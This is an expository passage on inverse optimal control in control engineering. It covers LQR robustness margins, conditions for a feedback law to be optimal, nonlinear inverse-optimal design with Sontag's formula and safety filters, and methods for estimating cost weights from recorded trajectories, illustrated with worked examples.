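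For the upright pendulum, where gravity adds a term θ to the acceleration, the weights become k₁(k₁ − 2) on the angle and k₂² − 2k₁ on its rate. The first is the one-state rule with a = 1, and the second is the car's rule. The engineer's trial-and-error gains of 3 and 3 satisfy both. Gains of 1.5 and 3 would also hold the pendulum up, but they are not optimal for any cost of the permitted kind.

### What happens to the guarantee in hardware

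Anderson and Moore note that no physical system has an infinite gain margin, because stray capacitance and time delays always limit it. In the car model, L shrinks like 1/ω at high frequencies, as it does for every optimal law, but Lehtomaki and colleagues observe that physical loops always fall off at least as fast as 1/ω², since every motor and sensor adds a lag. If L is close to −c/ω² at high frequencies, with c positive, then 1 + L is close to 1 − c/ω², which is less than one.

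Someone who measured the frequency response of a real LQR-controlled machine of this kind and applied the theorem strictly would conclude that its control law minimises no quadratic cost, even though an engineer computed the law by minimising one. The test makes sense only over the frequencies at which the plant model is meant to hold, and a violation well above them is due more to the motor than to the law.

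The margins also cover only modelling errors that multiply the whole feedback signal. Chen traces a dispute over other kinds. In 1984 Soroka and a colleague showed that small changes to the plant's input matrix can destabilise an LQR design, and a 1996 paper by Zhang and a colleague raised a similar objection about variations in the open-loop gain. Both use extreme examples, in which the cost function penalises effort very little compared with error, so the gains are very large. These examples don't contradict the theorem, but they show that the 60-degree phase margin doesn't guarantee robustness to other modelling errors.

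### Several inputs

Brian Anderson extended the inequality to several inputs in 1966. The return difference becomes a matrix, F(s) = I + K(sI − A)⁻¹B, and an optimal law satisfies

F(jω)\*RF(jω) ≥ R at every frequency,

meaning that the left side minus the right is a matrix that never gives a negative value. The algebra is the same as before. The practical difference is that R no longer reduces to a harmless factor of one. It sets the relative prices of the inputs, and an observer who sees only the law doesn't know them. MacFarlane found a partial way round this in 1970: whatever R is, every eigenvalue of F must have magnitude at least one, so a single eigenvalue below one is enough to rule a law out.

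Robustness suffers more with several inputs. Lehtomaki and colleagues prove that the gain margin of one half to infinity and the phase margin of 60 degrees hold in all inputs at once if R is diagonal, so that the cost contains no products of different inputs. Without that condition, they construct an optimal two-input regulator that an arbitrarily small error in one actuator's gain can destabilise, and the error needed shrinks as the coupling between the two actuators grows. They explain that the margins still hold at a point inside the controller's calculations, after R has mixed the signals, but not at the plant's input, where the errors occur. The link between optimality and insensitivity is therefore exact for one input, but for several inputs it depends on how the designer weights them in the cost.

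### Conditions without frequencies

Antony Jameson and Eliezer Kreindler took another route in 1973 and worked with the matrices directly. Their starting point is the formula for the optimal gains, written as RK = B'P. Multiplying by B gives

RKB = B'PB,

and the right side is symmetric because P is. So a law can be optimal only if some positive R makes RKB symmetric. Such an R exists exactly when the matrix KB, which has one row and one column per input, has a full set of independent real eigenvectors.

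A point moving in a plane shows what this rules out. Let the input be the velocity, dx/dt = u, so that B is the identity, and let the law be

u₁ = −x₁ − x₂,  u₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The loop is stable, and the point spirals into the origin. But KB has the complex eigenvalues 1 ± j and no real eigenvectors, so no choice of Q and R makes the spiral optimal. When the cost weights the two inputs equally, the optimal velocity points in the direction in which the value function V decreases fastest, and such a velocity field has no rotation. Unequal weights stretch the field but cannot make it spiral.

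If the value function must also be non-negative, KB must also have no negative eigenvalues and the same rank as K. The rank condition excludes a driver who steers by u = −y and ignores speed, because KB is then zero while K is not. If KB is zero, the value function has no curvature in the direction in which steering acts. A quadratic function that is never negative must then have no slope in that direction either, so the driver would have no reason to steer.

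These conditions concern R and P, and the Riccati equation then supplies whatever Q is left over:

Q = K'RK − A'P − PA.

Nothing keeps this Q from being negative for some states. That makes the test far more permissive than Kalman's. For a single input it asks little more than that KB, now one number, be positive. The car with gains (1, 1) passes, with V = (y + v)² and the cost y² − v² + u², because

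y² − v² + u² + dV/dt = (u + y + v)².

By the completing-the-square argument used for LQR, u = −y − v has a lower cost than every other input that brings the car to rest at the centre. But this cost rewards the driver for moving sideways, and optimality for it does not bring the guarantees about disturbances or margins. Similarly, a gain of 0.5 on the one-state plant with a = 1 is optimal over any finite horizon if the cost includes a suitable penalty on the final state, even though the state grows without limit.

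Li, Yao and Hu (2018), in *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem*, write that the 1973 result is weak because it guarantees neither a non-negative Q nor, when the gains vary with time, a constant Q. Several authors tightened the conditions during the 1980s. Researchers now search for suitable matrices by computer. For a known law, the equations B'P = RK and A'P + PA − K'RK + Q = 0 are linear in the unknowns P, Q and R. Together with the sign requirements on these matrices, they form a *linear matrix inequality*, a standard convex problem that software can solve or show to be infeasible.

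Time-varying gains arise whenever the problem has a deadline, and Li and colleagues give what they describe as the first complete conditions for that case. The one-state plant shows the idea. With a deadline, the gain k(t) of an optimal law obeys −dk/dt = 2ak − k² + q, so an observer can compute

q = k² − 2ak − dk/dt

at each moment. The law is optimal for a constant state weight only if this number comes out the same throughout and is not negative, and the final gain must not be negative either. With a = 1, q = 3 and no charge on the final state, the gain starts near 3 if the deadline is far away and falls to zero at the end. Along the way it passes through 1.5, a value that fails the test for problems without a deadline. An observer who sampled the gain at that moment and assumed that it was constant would wrongly conclude that the controller was not optimising anything.

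### Cross terms and the meaning of "optimal"

All these tests forbid terms that multiply the input by the state. Kreindler and Jameson's result that every linear law becomes optimal once such terms are allowed, from *Optimality of linear control systems* (1972), has a short explanation. Take any law u = −Kx, any positive R and any quadratic function V = x'Px, and define the running cost as

ℓ = (u + Kx)'R(u + Kx) − dV/dt.

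Adding dV/dt back leaves a square that is zero only when u = −Kx. So if this law brings the state to zero, it is optimal among all inputs that do. When expanded, the cost contains the cross term 2u'(RK − B'P)x, which vanishes exactly when B'P = RK. Jameson and Kreindler started from this equation a year later. The difficulty of the inverse problem for linear laws is removing the cross term while keeping Q non-negative.

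Every stabilising law is optimal for some quadratic cost with a cross term, even if the cost must be positive for every nonzero combination of state and input. To construct such a cost, one can choose P so that V falls along every closed-loop trajectory, and then make R large enough for ℓ to satisfy this condition. Calling a law optimal in this sense therefore adds nothing to calling it stabilising.

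Nor do the costs that result have to look contrived. Return to dx/dt = x + u with the gain 1.5, which failed the test. It minimises

2u² + 4ux + 2.5x² = 2(u + x)² + ½x²,

and since u + x is dx/dt, the cost is simply 2(dx/dt)² + ½x². It charges for being away from zero and for moving fast, which is as reasonable a pair of objectives as error and effort. A passenger might well prefer it. Still, the law doubles a constant disturbance, becomes unstable if its gain drops by a third, and has a phase margin of 48 degrees.

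The good behaviour of LQR therefore comes from minimising a cost that penalises the input separately from the state, not from optimality as such. An observer who excludes cross terms is making an assumption about what the controller's cost penalises. A gain of 1.5 is suboptimal if the cost penalises the input but optimal if it penalises motion, and we cannot tell which is true from the feedback law alone.

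## Stabilising nonlinear controllers that also minimise a cost

Kalman's test needs a frequency response, which a nonlinear plant does not have. The forward problem is also hard to solve, because the HJB equation for a nonlinear plant rarely has a closed-form solution. *Inverse optimality* avoids both obstacles. As with the lane-keeping assistant, the designer starts from a function V that can prove stability and works out the cost last.

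### Reading the cost off the law

Let the plant be dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u and the running cost l(x) + u'R(x)u. The price of effort R may now vary with the state, but it must charge something for every nonzero input. Two abbreviations help:

a(x) = ∇V·f,  b(x) = g'∇V.

Here a is the rate at which V changes with no input, and b measures how strongly each input affects that rate, so dV/dt = a + b'u. The optimal input and the HJB equation become

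u\* = −½R⁻¹b,  0 = l + a − ¼b'R⁻¹b.

In the forward problem, l and R are known and V is not, which makes this a partial differential equation. If the designer chooses V and R instead, the same equation gives the missing part of the cost by differentiation and arithmetic:

l = ¼b'R⁻¹b − a.

This l could be negative, and the cost would then reward states away from equilibrium. Under only half of u\*, V changes at the rate a − ¼b'R⁻¹b, which is −l, so l is positive exactly when half the law is enough to make V fall. A designer who has a law of the form −R⁻¹b that makes V fall everywhere away from the equilibrium can therefore double it to get an optimal one.

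The proof of optimality is the completed square from the LQR example:

l + u'Ru + dV/dt = (u − u\*)'R(u − u\*).

As there, only u\* makes the integral of the right-hand side zero.

The same factor of two separated the stabilising gains from the optimal ones for the unstable linear plant with one state. Doubling works only if the law has the right form, though. The car with gains (1, 0.5) is stable, but the doubled gains (2, 1) still fail Kalman's test because no suitable V has a slope that produces that law. *Inverse Optimal Stabilization of a Rigid Spacecraft* (Krstic and Tsiotras, 1999) points out that any factor of two or more works, with a different cost for each.

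### A plant with a helpful nonlinearity

In the system dx/dt = −x³ + u, the cubic term pulls the state towards zero, strongly when x is large but very weakly when x is small. Without any input, the state falls from 10 to 1 in about half a time unit but takes another 49.5 units to reach 0.1, so a controller is useful mainly near the origin.

A common way to design a nonlinear controller is to cancel the nonlinearity and replace it with a linear law. For this plant that means u = x³ − x, which leaves dx/dt = −x. At x = 10 the input is +990, which pushes the state away from zero, against the cubic term. This large input slows the plant, whose state now takes 2.3 time units to fall from 10 to 1.

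Now minimise x² + u² instead. With one state, the HJB equation is a quadratic in the slope of V:

x² − x³V' − ¼(V')² = 0.

The root that makes V positive is V' = 2x√(x⁴ + 1) − 2x³, and since u = −½V', the optimal law is

u = x³ − x√(x⁴ + 1).

For large x, this input is close to −1/(2x), so the controller does almost nothing where the plant needs no control. Near zero, the input is close to −x. Its size never exceeds 0.44. The closed loop, dx/dt = −x√(x⁴ + 1), moves toward zero at least as fast at every x as it would under the cancelling law.

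Most plants do not allow such a direct solution. The inverse method needs only a guess for V, and the obvious one is V = x² with R = 1. Then b = 2x and a = −2x⁴, so the law is u = −x and the cost is

l + u² = x² + 2x⁴ + u².

Both state terms are positive, so this is a sensible cost, though not the original one. The table compares the laws by the original cost, starting from x = 10.

| Law | Input at x = 10 | Total of x² + u² |
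|---|---|---|
| No input | 0 | Infinite |
| Cancelling, u = x³ − x | +990 | About 162,000 |
| Inverse design, u = −x | −10 | 4.6 |
| Optimal for x² + u² | −0.05 | 2.9 |

Doing nothing has an infinite cost because the state approaches zero too slowly for the integral of x² to converge.

The cancelling law isn't optimal for any cost of the permitted kind. Since the running cost is never negative, V must fall as the state approaches zero, so an optimal input never pushes the state away from zero. The cancelling law does so whenever |x| is above 1. It is also fragile, because if the actuator delivers one per cent more input than commanded, the closed loop becomes dx/dt = 0.01x³ − 1.01x, and any state that starts with |x| above about 10.05 escapes to infinity in finite time.

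### Control Lyapunov functions and Sontag's formula

Not every V will do. Where b is zero, no input can change the rate at which V moves, so V has to fall there without help. A *control Lyapunov function* is a smooth function that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, grows without bound far away, and satisfies this condition:

if b(x) = 0 and x is not the equilibrium, then a(x) < 0.

Where b is not zero, the designer can make R small enough that ¼b'R⁻¹b exceeds a. Any control Lyapunov function can therefore be the value function of some problem with a positive state cost.

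Eduardo Sontag gave an explicit law that works for every such function. Where b is nonzero,

u = −b · (a + √(a² + (b'b)²)) / (b'b),

and where b is zero, so is u. Substituting this into dV/dt = a + b'u gives −√(a² + (b'b)²), which is negative everywhere away from the equilibrium. If a is strongly negative, the numerator is close to zero and the controller stays out of the way. If a is positive, the input overcomes it.

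For the cubic plant, take V = x²/2, so that a = −x⁴ and b = x. Sontag's formula then gives u = x³ − x√(x⁴ + 1), which is the law that minimises x² + u², without any equation to solve. The cost that the inverse method associates with this V is different, however. It is

½(x² + √(x⁴ + 1)) · (x² + u²),

the original cost multiplied by a weight that grows with distance from the origin. One law minimises both.

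The exact match with x² + u² holds only for plants with one state. With more states, Sontag's law still minimises a cost with state term ½(√(a² + (b'b)²) − a), which is never negative, but the weight on control effort varies with the state. This weight grows without bound near states where b is zero and V falls without control. Subtracting a small constant multiple of b from the law keeps the weight bounded and makes V fall faster.

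The formula turns a control Lyapunov function into a controller, but somebody still has to find the function. For plants built as a chain, in which the input drives one part and that part drives the next, *backstepping* constructs it one link at a time. Krstic and Tsiotras used it to turn a spacecraft to a given orientation and stop it there. Torque changes the angular velocity, and angular velocity changes the orientation ρ, a vector that is zero at the target. They first pretended that they could set the angular velocity directly and chose −k₁ρ, which brings the orientation to its target. They then chose a torque that drives the real angular velocity ω towards that value. The resulting function is

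V = ½k₁²|ρ|² + ½|ω + k₁ρ|².

Krstic and Tsiotras believed that theirs was the first feedback law for this problem to minimise a cost on orientation, angular velocity and torque together. The cost penalises torque less when the spacecraft is further from its target orientation, so the controller acts more forcefully there. Near the target, the law reduces to an LQR. They simulated a body that started 2.5 radians (143 degrees) from its target. Changing the second gain, k₂, hardly altered the path but changed the torque a great deal.

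### The first inverse designs

Aerospace engineers had worked on the inverse problem for spacecraft thirty years earlier. Debs and Athans wanted only to stop a body from tumbling, and used its angular momentum about each of three axes as the state x. The gyroscopic terms move momentum from one axis to another but leave the sum of squares |x|² unchanged, so only the torques can reduce it. Debs and Athans required the minimum cost to be ½|x|², chose a torque law that would be easy to build, and solved the HJB equation for the penalties.

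For example, if the torque on each axis is −q times the momentum cubed, the state penalty grows as the fourth power of momentum and the torque penalty as the 4/3 power of torque. With higher odd powers of momentum in the control law, the torque penalty becomes almost linear. Debs and Athans considered this useful because the fuel that gas jets burn is roughly proportional to the torque. Their torque penalties did not have to be quadratic, unlike those in most later work.

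*The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator* (Yokoyama, 1969), a doctoral thesis, derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a given feedback law to minimise the sum of a state penalty and a quadratic penalty on control effort. The conditions cover a broad class of nonlinear plants with several inputs. For linear laws on controllable linear plants, the thesis also shows that if the cost is never negative and the effort penalty is quadratic, the state penalty must be quadratic too.

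### Robustness at the plant's input

Peter Moylan and Brian Anderson extended the link between optimality and robustness to nonlinear plants, first at a conference in 1971 and then in a journal article, *Nonlinear regulator theory and an inverse optimal control problem* (1973). Krstic and Tsiotras credit this work with introducing inverse optimality to nonlinear control and providing a nonlinear version of the return-difference inequality.

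The completed square shows how such an inequality arises. Set R to the identity, start the plant at equilibrium, and let a disturbance d enter with the control, so that the total input is u = u\* + d. Integrating the square up to any time T gives

∫|d|² dt = V(x(T)) + ∫(l + |u|²) dt ≥ ∫|u|² dt.

The total input reaching the plant never has more energy than the disturbance alone. In the linear case, this means the return difference is at least one at every frequency, but the energy inequality itself doesn't involve frequencies.

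The gain margin follows from the same equations. If the actuators deliver γ times the intended input, then

dV/dt = −l − ¼(2γ − 1)b'R⁻¹b.

If l is positive away from the equilibrium, V decreases for every γ ≥ 1/2, as it does under an optimal linear law. The argument does not depend on the particular form of l or R, though, as before, R must be diagonal if each actuator has its own error.

A nonlinear loop has no phase, so phase margin is replaced by a condition based on *passive* systems, which can store and dissipate energy but cannot generate it. According to *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (Krstic, 2021), Sepulchre, Jankovic and Kokotovic proved that a suitable controller keeps the plant stable even when the control signal passes through the identity plus any strictly passive system. This result corresponds to the 60-degree phase margin for linear plants.

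A sensible cost alone does not give this stronger guarantee. Krstic and Tsiotras obtain it by replacing the varying R⁻¹ with a multiple of the identity that is at least as large everywhere and depends only on V. The new law minimises a cost with a constant weight on the input, but it uses larger inputs, even at states where the plant needs none. Jankovic, Sepulchre and Kokotovic, in *CLF Based Designs with Robustness to Dynamic Input Uncertainties*, apply a similar redesign to Sontag's formula and give a condition under which it works.

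All these margins concern errors between the controller and the plant's input. They do not cover an error in f, which changes a, so l may no longer be positive. Krstic and Tsiotras acknowledge that their spacecraft law depends on the body's moments of inertia, which engineers may not know accurately, and leave that problem for later work.

### Disturbances and noise

About two decades after Moylan and Anderson, Freeman and Kokotovic revived the approach in the mid-1990s for plants with disturbances. They treated control as a game in which the controller minimises the cost and the disturbance maximises it. They also extended the control Lyapunov function to this setting by requiring that some input reduces it under any disturbance within the allowed limits. *Generating a robustly stabilizable class of nonlinear systems for a converse optimality* (2021) summarises their main result, which is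 that every such function solves the equation of a meaningful game, and the designer can compute the optimal control from the function without solving that equation.

Krstic and Li (1998) also designed controllers that solve a game of this kind. Instead of limiting the disturbance in advance, the designer can make it pay for its own energy. Add a disturbance w to the cubic plant, so that dx/dt = −x³ + u + w, and keep the law u = −x and V = x². If the disturbance pays 2w², direct substitution gives

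2x⁴ + ½x² + u² − 2w² + dV/dt = −½(x − 2w)².

The right-hand side is never positive, so the total of ½x² + 2x⁴ + u² is at most x₀² plus twice the energy of the disturbance, however large that energy is. Obtaining this bound requires reducing the state cost from x² + 2x⁴ to ½x² + 2x⁴.

Deng and Krstic carried the method over to plants with random noise. Noise adds a term to the average rate of change of V that depends on the curvature of V. Suppose that the cubic plant has noise of strength σx, which vanishes at the origin, and that the law is u = −kx with V = kx². The state cost becomes

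l = 2kx⁴ + k(k − σ²)x².

This is never negative if the gain k is at least σ². Stronger noise therefore requires a higher gain for the law to minimise a sensible cost. Deng and Krstic also treated noise of unknown covariance, making the covariance the opposing player in the game.

### Safety filters

Some controllers instead keep the state out of a dangerous region while another controller, or a person, decides where to go. Such a controller, called a *safety filter*, corrects the nominal command u₀ when necessary. The designer describes the safe region with a *barrier function* h, which is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The standard filter makes the smallest correction that stops h from falling too fast.

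This is the smallest safe correction at each moment, but Krstic shows that it isn't optimal over an infinite horizon. Doubling the correction makes it optimal for a cost that penalises lost safety and departures from the nominal command. Take a robot that moves along a line, dx/dt = u, and must stop before a wall at x = 0. The standard filter limits its approach speed in m/s to its distance from the wall in metres, so u is the smaller of the operator's command u₀ and the distance −x. If the robot is two metres away, both filters leave a command of 1 m/s unchanged. If the command is 3 m/s, the standard filter allows 2 m/s and the doubled one 1 m/s. If the command is 5 m/s, the doubled filter makes the robot back away at 1 m/s. Krstic acknowledges that these filters are conservative.

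Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025) show in *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* that the doubled filter inherits the gain margin only in some cases. A faulty actuator scales the whole input, including the nominal command, but the cost penalises only the correction.

A boat at the edge of a restricted area illustrates this. A current carries it away from the area at 1 m/s, and the pilot steers towards the area at 1.5 m/s. The doubled filter cuts the command to 0.5 m/s, and the boat drifts safely away at 0.5 m/s. If the engine turns out to be more than twice as strong as the model assumes, the boat enters the area. Lyu and colleagues find the following pattern for plants without disturbances:

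| Plant alone, at the boundary | Nominal command | Safe changes in gain |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Reduction by up to half |
| Unsafe | Safe | Any increase |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Anything from one half upwards |

Even then, a large disturbance combined with a gain error may push the state so far outside the safe region that it does not return. Lyu and colleagues therefore propose a stronger correction that restores the full margin in every case and brings the state back from anywhere, but it requires more control effort.

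### A cost that nobody chose

The obvious objection to inverse optimality is that the designer never wanted the cost that the law minimises. For the cubic plant, that cost is x² + 2x⁴ + u², and its fourth-power term comes from the plant's cubic term. If the plant had 2x³ in place of x³, the same law would minimise x² + 4x⁴ + u². Krstic and Tsiotras concede that the cost depends on the plant's dynamics and that this restricts the choice of cost, but they consider the restriction acceptable in exchange for avoiding the HJB equation.

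Debs and Athans answered this in 1968 by arguing that the choice of cost is often subjective anyway. An engineer could try several simple laws, look at the penalties associated with each, and pick the law and penalty that together make the most physical sense. Optimal control would then be a design tool rather than a "straight-jacket".

The better reply is that a designer who wants the gain margin can treat the cost as a certificate of robustness. Which cost the law minimises doesn't matter for this purpose, because the proof requires only that l and R are positive.

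That reply doesn't extend to performance. The law u = −0.01x is also inverse optimal for the cubic plant, with the cost 0.0001x² + 0.02x⁴ + u², and it has the full gain margin, but near the origin the state decays a hundred times more slowly than under u = −x. Inverse optimality alone doesn't show how quickly the state will settle, so a designer who needs a guaranteed settling time has to build that requirement in separately.

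Designers can still choose part of the cost. In *Backstepping Design with Local Optimality Matching*, Pan, Ezal and colleagues (2001) construct control laws for chain-like plants. Near the equilibrium, these laws match the law that is optimal for the designer's own cost, to any desired order, and they are inverse optimal everywhere. The designer's cost then governs small deviations, where the plant spends most of its time, and the inverse method supplies a cost for large ones. On the cubic plant, u = −x matches the optimal law to first order, but its cost from a starting state of 10 is about 60 per cent higher.

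## Estimating the cost from recorded states and inputs

A designer who uses inverse optimality chooses V, but a researcher who has only a recording of someone else's controller has to find the cost some other way. The usual approach assumes that the plant is known and deterministic, and that the running cost is a weighted sum of features,

ℓ(x, u) = θ₁φ₁(x, u) + θ₂φ₂(x, u) + …

The researcher picks the features φ and estimates the ratios of the weights θ, since their overall scale doesn't affect the behaviour.

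Take a cart on a rail, x metres from a mark. In each step the controller moves it by u, so the next position is x + u. A log of two steps contains the positions 5, 2 and 1 and the moves −3 and −1. The researcher assumes that the controller minimises

q(x₁² + x₂²) + r(u₀² + u₁²).

The true weights are q = r = 1, which the researcher doesn't know.

### Bilevel methods

A bilevel method starts with a guess of the weights, solves the forward problem for them, compares the predicted trajectory with the recorded one and adjusts the guess. For the cart with r = 1, guessing q = 2 gives predicted positions of 1.36 and 0.45 after the two moves, so the predicted cart approaches the mark faster than the recorded one. Guessing q = 0.5 gives 2.73 and 1.82, which is too slow. The sum of squared position errors is 0.70 for q = 2, 1.20 for q = 0.5 and zero for q = 1.

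However, every guess requires a complete forward solution. For a nonlinear plant, each solution is itself a numerical optimisation, and the outer search may need a hundred of them. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, point out that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently.

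*A penalty-type method for relaxed inverse optimal control problems* (2026) needs only one forward solution per iteration because it does not require the fitted trajectory to be exactly optimal. The trajectory's cost may slightly exceed the minimum, and a penalty discourages any larger excess.

### Residual methods

Residual methods never solve the forward problem. If the recorded moves are optimal, no small change to either of them can lower the cost. A small change to u₀ shifts both later positions, while a change to u₁ shifts only the last one. Half the derivative of the cost with respect to each move is therefore

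e₀ = q(x₁ + x₂) + r u₀ = 3q − 3r,

e₁ = q x₂ + r u₁ = q − r.

These are the *residuals*, and both are zero for the right weights. They are also zero for q = r = 0, a cost that makes every behaviour optimal. The researcher has to exclude this solution with a normalisation such as r = 1. Minimising (3q − 3)² + (q − 1)² then gives q = 1. The residuals are linear in the weights, so this is an ordinary least-squares problem even when the plant is complicated.

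In longer recordings, each input affects many later states. A *costate* p keeps track of these effects. It is the rate at which the remaining cost rises with each state variable, which makes it the slope of the value function along the recording. In continuous time, *Pontryagin's minimum principle* says that an optimal trajectory satisfies

dp/dt = −∂H/∂x,  0 = ∂H/∂u,  where H = ℓ(x, u) + p'f(x, u).

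With the recorded x and u substituted in, both equations are linear in the unknown weights and costates. Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013), in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, minimise the squared violation of these equations, integrated over the recording. This is itself an LQR problem, whose "state" consists of the weights and the costate and whose "input" is dp/dt. Solving it takes one Riccati equation and a small least-squares problem with a normalisation, such as setting one weight to 1.

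If the plant has limits, such as a maximum motor torque, the *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions* apply instead. They give each limit a *multiplier* that is never negative and is zero unless the trajectory touches the limit. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, write these conditions as a regression whose unknowns are the weights, the costates and the multipliers.

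### A comparison on clean data

Johnson and colleagues compared their residual method with a bilevel method by Mombaur and colleagues and with two *max-margin* methods from machine learning. Max-margin methods add up each feature along a trajectory and look for weights that give the recorded trajectory a lower cost than the alternatives, by as wide a margin as possible. Abbeel and Ng use the trajectories predicted by earlier guesses of the weights as the alternatives. Ratliff and colleagues consider all possible trajectories and require a wider margin for those that differ more from the recording. Both max-margin methods solve forward problems repeatedly.

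The test systems were a random linear plant with a quadratic cost, a unicycle with a quadratic cost, and an elastic rod held at both ends. The rod settles into a shape that locally minimises its elastic energy, so its stiffnesses serve as the weights. Each method received one perfect recording and the correct features. The results are averages over 50 trials.

| System | Measure | Bilevel | Abbeel and Ng | Ratliff and colleagues | Residual |
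|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear plant | Time (s) | 280 | 68 | 117 | 4 |
| | Forward problems | 129 | 28 | 48 | 0 |
| | Error in weights | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.00000006 |
| Unicycle | Time (s) | 448 | 63 | 280 | 2 |
| | Forward problems | 133 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| | Error in weights | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.00003 |
| Elastic rod | Time (s) | 95 | 9 | 15 | 1 |
| | Forward problems | 71 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
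| | Error in weights | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.00004 |

The residual method was the fastest and by far the most accurate on all three systems. The max-margin methods reproduced the trajectories better than their weight errors suggest, because they are designed to match the recorded behaviour and several sets of weights can do that. On the rod, Abbeel and Ng's method had a weight error of 0.89 but a squared trajectory error of only 0.008.

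However, the residual method has an advantage when recordings are perfect, because it takes derivatives at the recorded points and treats them as exact. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged this assumption and left noisy, partial measurements for later work.

### Noisy recordings

The cart shows what noise does. Suppose the researcher records the same two moves many times with a position sensor whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and minimises the sum of all the squared residuals with r = 1. The estimate is

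q = −[(x₁ + x₂)u₀ + x₂u₁] / [(x₁ + x₂)² + x₂²],

with the top and bottom each averaged over the recordings. The top averages to 10, as it would without noise. On the bottom, the errors are squared and cannot cancel, so it averages to 10 + 3 × 0.25 = 10.75. The estimate therefore converges to 0.93, and with errors of one metre it converges to 0.77. More data only makes the researcher more certain of the wrong answer. Fixing q = 1 and estimating r happens to remove the bias here, but noise in the recorded moves would then bias r.

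The bilevel method doesn't have this problem because it compares predicted and measured positions directly. Over many recordings, the measured positions average to 2 and 1, and only q = 1 gives those positions.

Menner and Zeilinger (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers*, proved that the bias occurs generally for linear plants with quadratic costs. Noise adds a term that grows with the weights to the squared residual, so least squares without a normalisation shrinks them all towards zero. They proposed two bilevel methods that choose the weights under which the recorded inputs are most likely. One also estimates the true starting state, and that method's expected likelihood is highest at the true weights.

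They tested all three methods on a linear and a nonlinear plant with limited inputs, running 1,000 trials at each noise level. The residual method's prediction error rose fastest as the noise grew. On the linear plant, the residual method took 0.15 seconds, while the two bilevel methods took 1.2 and 3.1 seconds. For a problem this small, the bilevel methods' greater accuracy takes little extra time.

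Bečanović and colleagues looked for a method as accurate as a bilevel search but with less computation. Their *single-level* method treats the noise-free trajectory as an unknown, along with the weights and multipliers. It requires all three to satisfy the KKT conditions exactly and minimises the distance between the trajectory and the data. A residual method instead inserts the noisy data into the KKT conditions.

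In one simulation, a two-joint arm reached for a point in 1.2 seconds, with a cost made of five features, such as joint torque and hand speed. Noise of between 0.1 and 10 degrees was added to the joint angles. The single-level method took 0.55 seconds on average, compared with 8.24 seconds for an ordinary bilevel search. The error in the recovered trajectory grew in proportion to the noise, and the recovered weights were close to the true ones at most noise levels.

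At some noise levels the weights were wrong even though the trajectory fitted well. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to features that rise and fall together, such as joint velocity and joint jerk. Shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes the best movement, so a little noise can determine how the estimate divides the weight between them. They used only one recording per estimate and expect several to help.

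The study thus found single-level methods fairly reliable under noise. The exceptions are residual methods, which Colombel, Daney and Charpillet had examined in 2022. According to Bečanović and colleagues, that work found large errors in both weights and trajectories with only 0.1 degrees of noise. Bečanović and colleagues also complain that researchers who use residual methods on human movement rarely check whether solving the forward problem with the recovered weights reproduces the data. This check takes only one forward solution and would expose many bad estimates.

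### Noise near a limit

Limits make residual methods more fragile still. Suppose the cart can move at most two metres per step. With q = r = 1, the best moves are then −2 and −1.5, which take it from 5 to 3 and then to 1.5. The first move is at its limit, so its equation includes a price λ:

4.5q − 2r − λ = 0,  1.5q − 1.5r = 0.

The second equation gives q = r, and the multiplier λ accounts for the remainder in the first. But if a one-centimetre error makes the recorded first move −1.99, the cart appears not to have reached its limit. The method then sets λ to zero, and least squares with r = 1 gives q = 0.5, half the previous estimate.

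Rickenbach and colleagues note that with continuous noise, a measured value lands exactly on a limit with probability zero. The standard method therefore treats nearly every active limit as inactive or violated. They instead replace each limit with a steep penalty for crossing it, and prove that this leaves the estimate unchanged on perfect data. A smoothed version of the penalty also acts slightly inside the limit, so a reading of −1.99 no longer makes the limit count as inactive. On three simulated systems with noise, their method gave better estimates than the usual relaxations.

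Menner and Zeilinger instead search over the possible sets of active limits. For each set, they calculate an upper bound on the likelihood of the data, which lets them discard most sets without estimating any weights.

### Wrong features

The methods above can only find a cost that the features can express. Suppose the researcher leaves out x₁², believing that the final position is the only position the cart's controller penalises. With r = 1, the residuals for the clean log become q − 3 and q − 1, and the best compromise is q = 2. A bilevel method that matches positions returns q = 3.7 because it minimises a different error. Neither cost reproduces the log, in which the cart moves to 2 and then 1. With q = 2 it would move to 3 and then 1, and with q = 3.7 to 2.8 and then 0.6.

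Residuals that stay well above zero on clean data show that the cost model is missing a feature. If the data are noisy, the researcher has to judge whether the misfit is too large or too regular to be due to noise. Collecting more data or using a better optimiser will not correct for the missing feature.

Bečanović and colleagues always gave their method the correct features, so their results don't show how it performs with wrong ones. Johnson and colleagues tested this, but only on perfect recordings. They added sine and cosine terms of varying size to the true cost and left them out of the features. When the added terms were large, all four methods predicted the trajectories about equally well. As the terms shrank, the residual method kept getting more accurate on the linear plant and the unicycle, while the other methods levelled off at the accuracy they had reached with correct features.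 A slightly incomplete list of features therefore harms a residual method much less than slightly noisy data can.

### Local optimality and reuse

Residual and single-level methods both rely on first-order conditions, which require only that the cost be flat at the recorded trajectory. A maximum, a saddle point, or a local minimum far worse than the best one also satisfies these conditions.

Suppose a robot has to pass a post, and y is its sideways position relative to the post in metres, positive to the right. Its direct route would pass at y = 0.2. The cost is a weighted sum of the squared detour (y − 0.2)², whose weight is fixed at 1, and a closeness term e^(−y²), whose weight is unknown. A recording shows the robot passing one metre to the left of the post. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero at y = −1 gives a closeness weight of 3.26, with zero residual.

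The recovered cost is flat at three places:

| Sideways position y (m) | Cost | Type |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.64 | Local minimum |
| −0.09 | 3.32 | Local maximum |
| 1.17 | 1.77 | Global minimum |

A planner that properly minimises this cost will pass on the right, whereas the recorded robot went left, perhaps to avoid something that isn't among the features. The residual doesn't reveal this. The same weights would also have perfectly explained a recording of the robot driving almost straight into the post, at y = −0.09.

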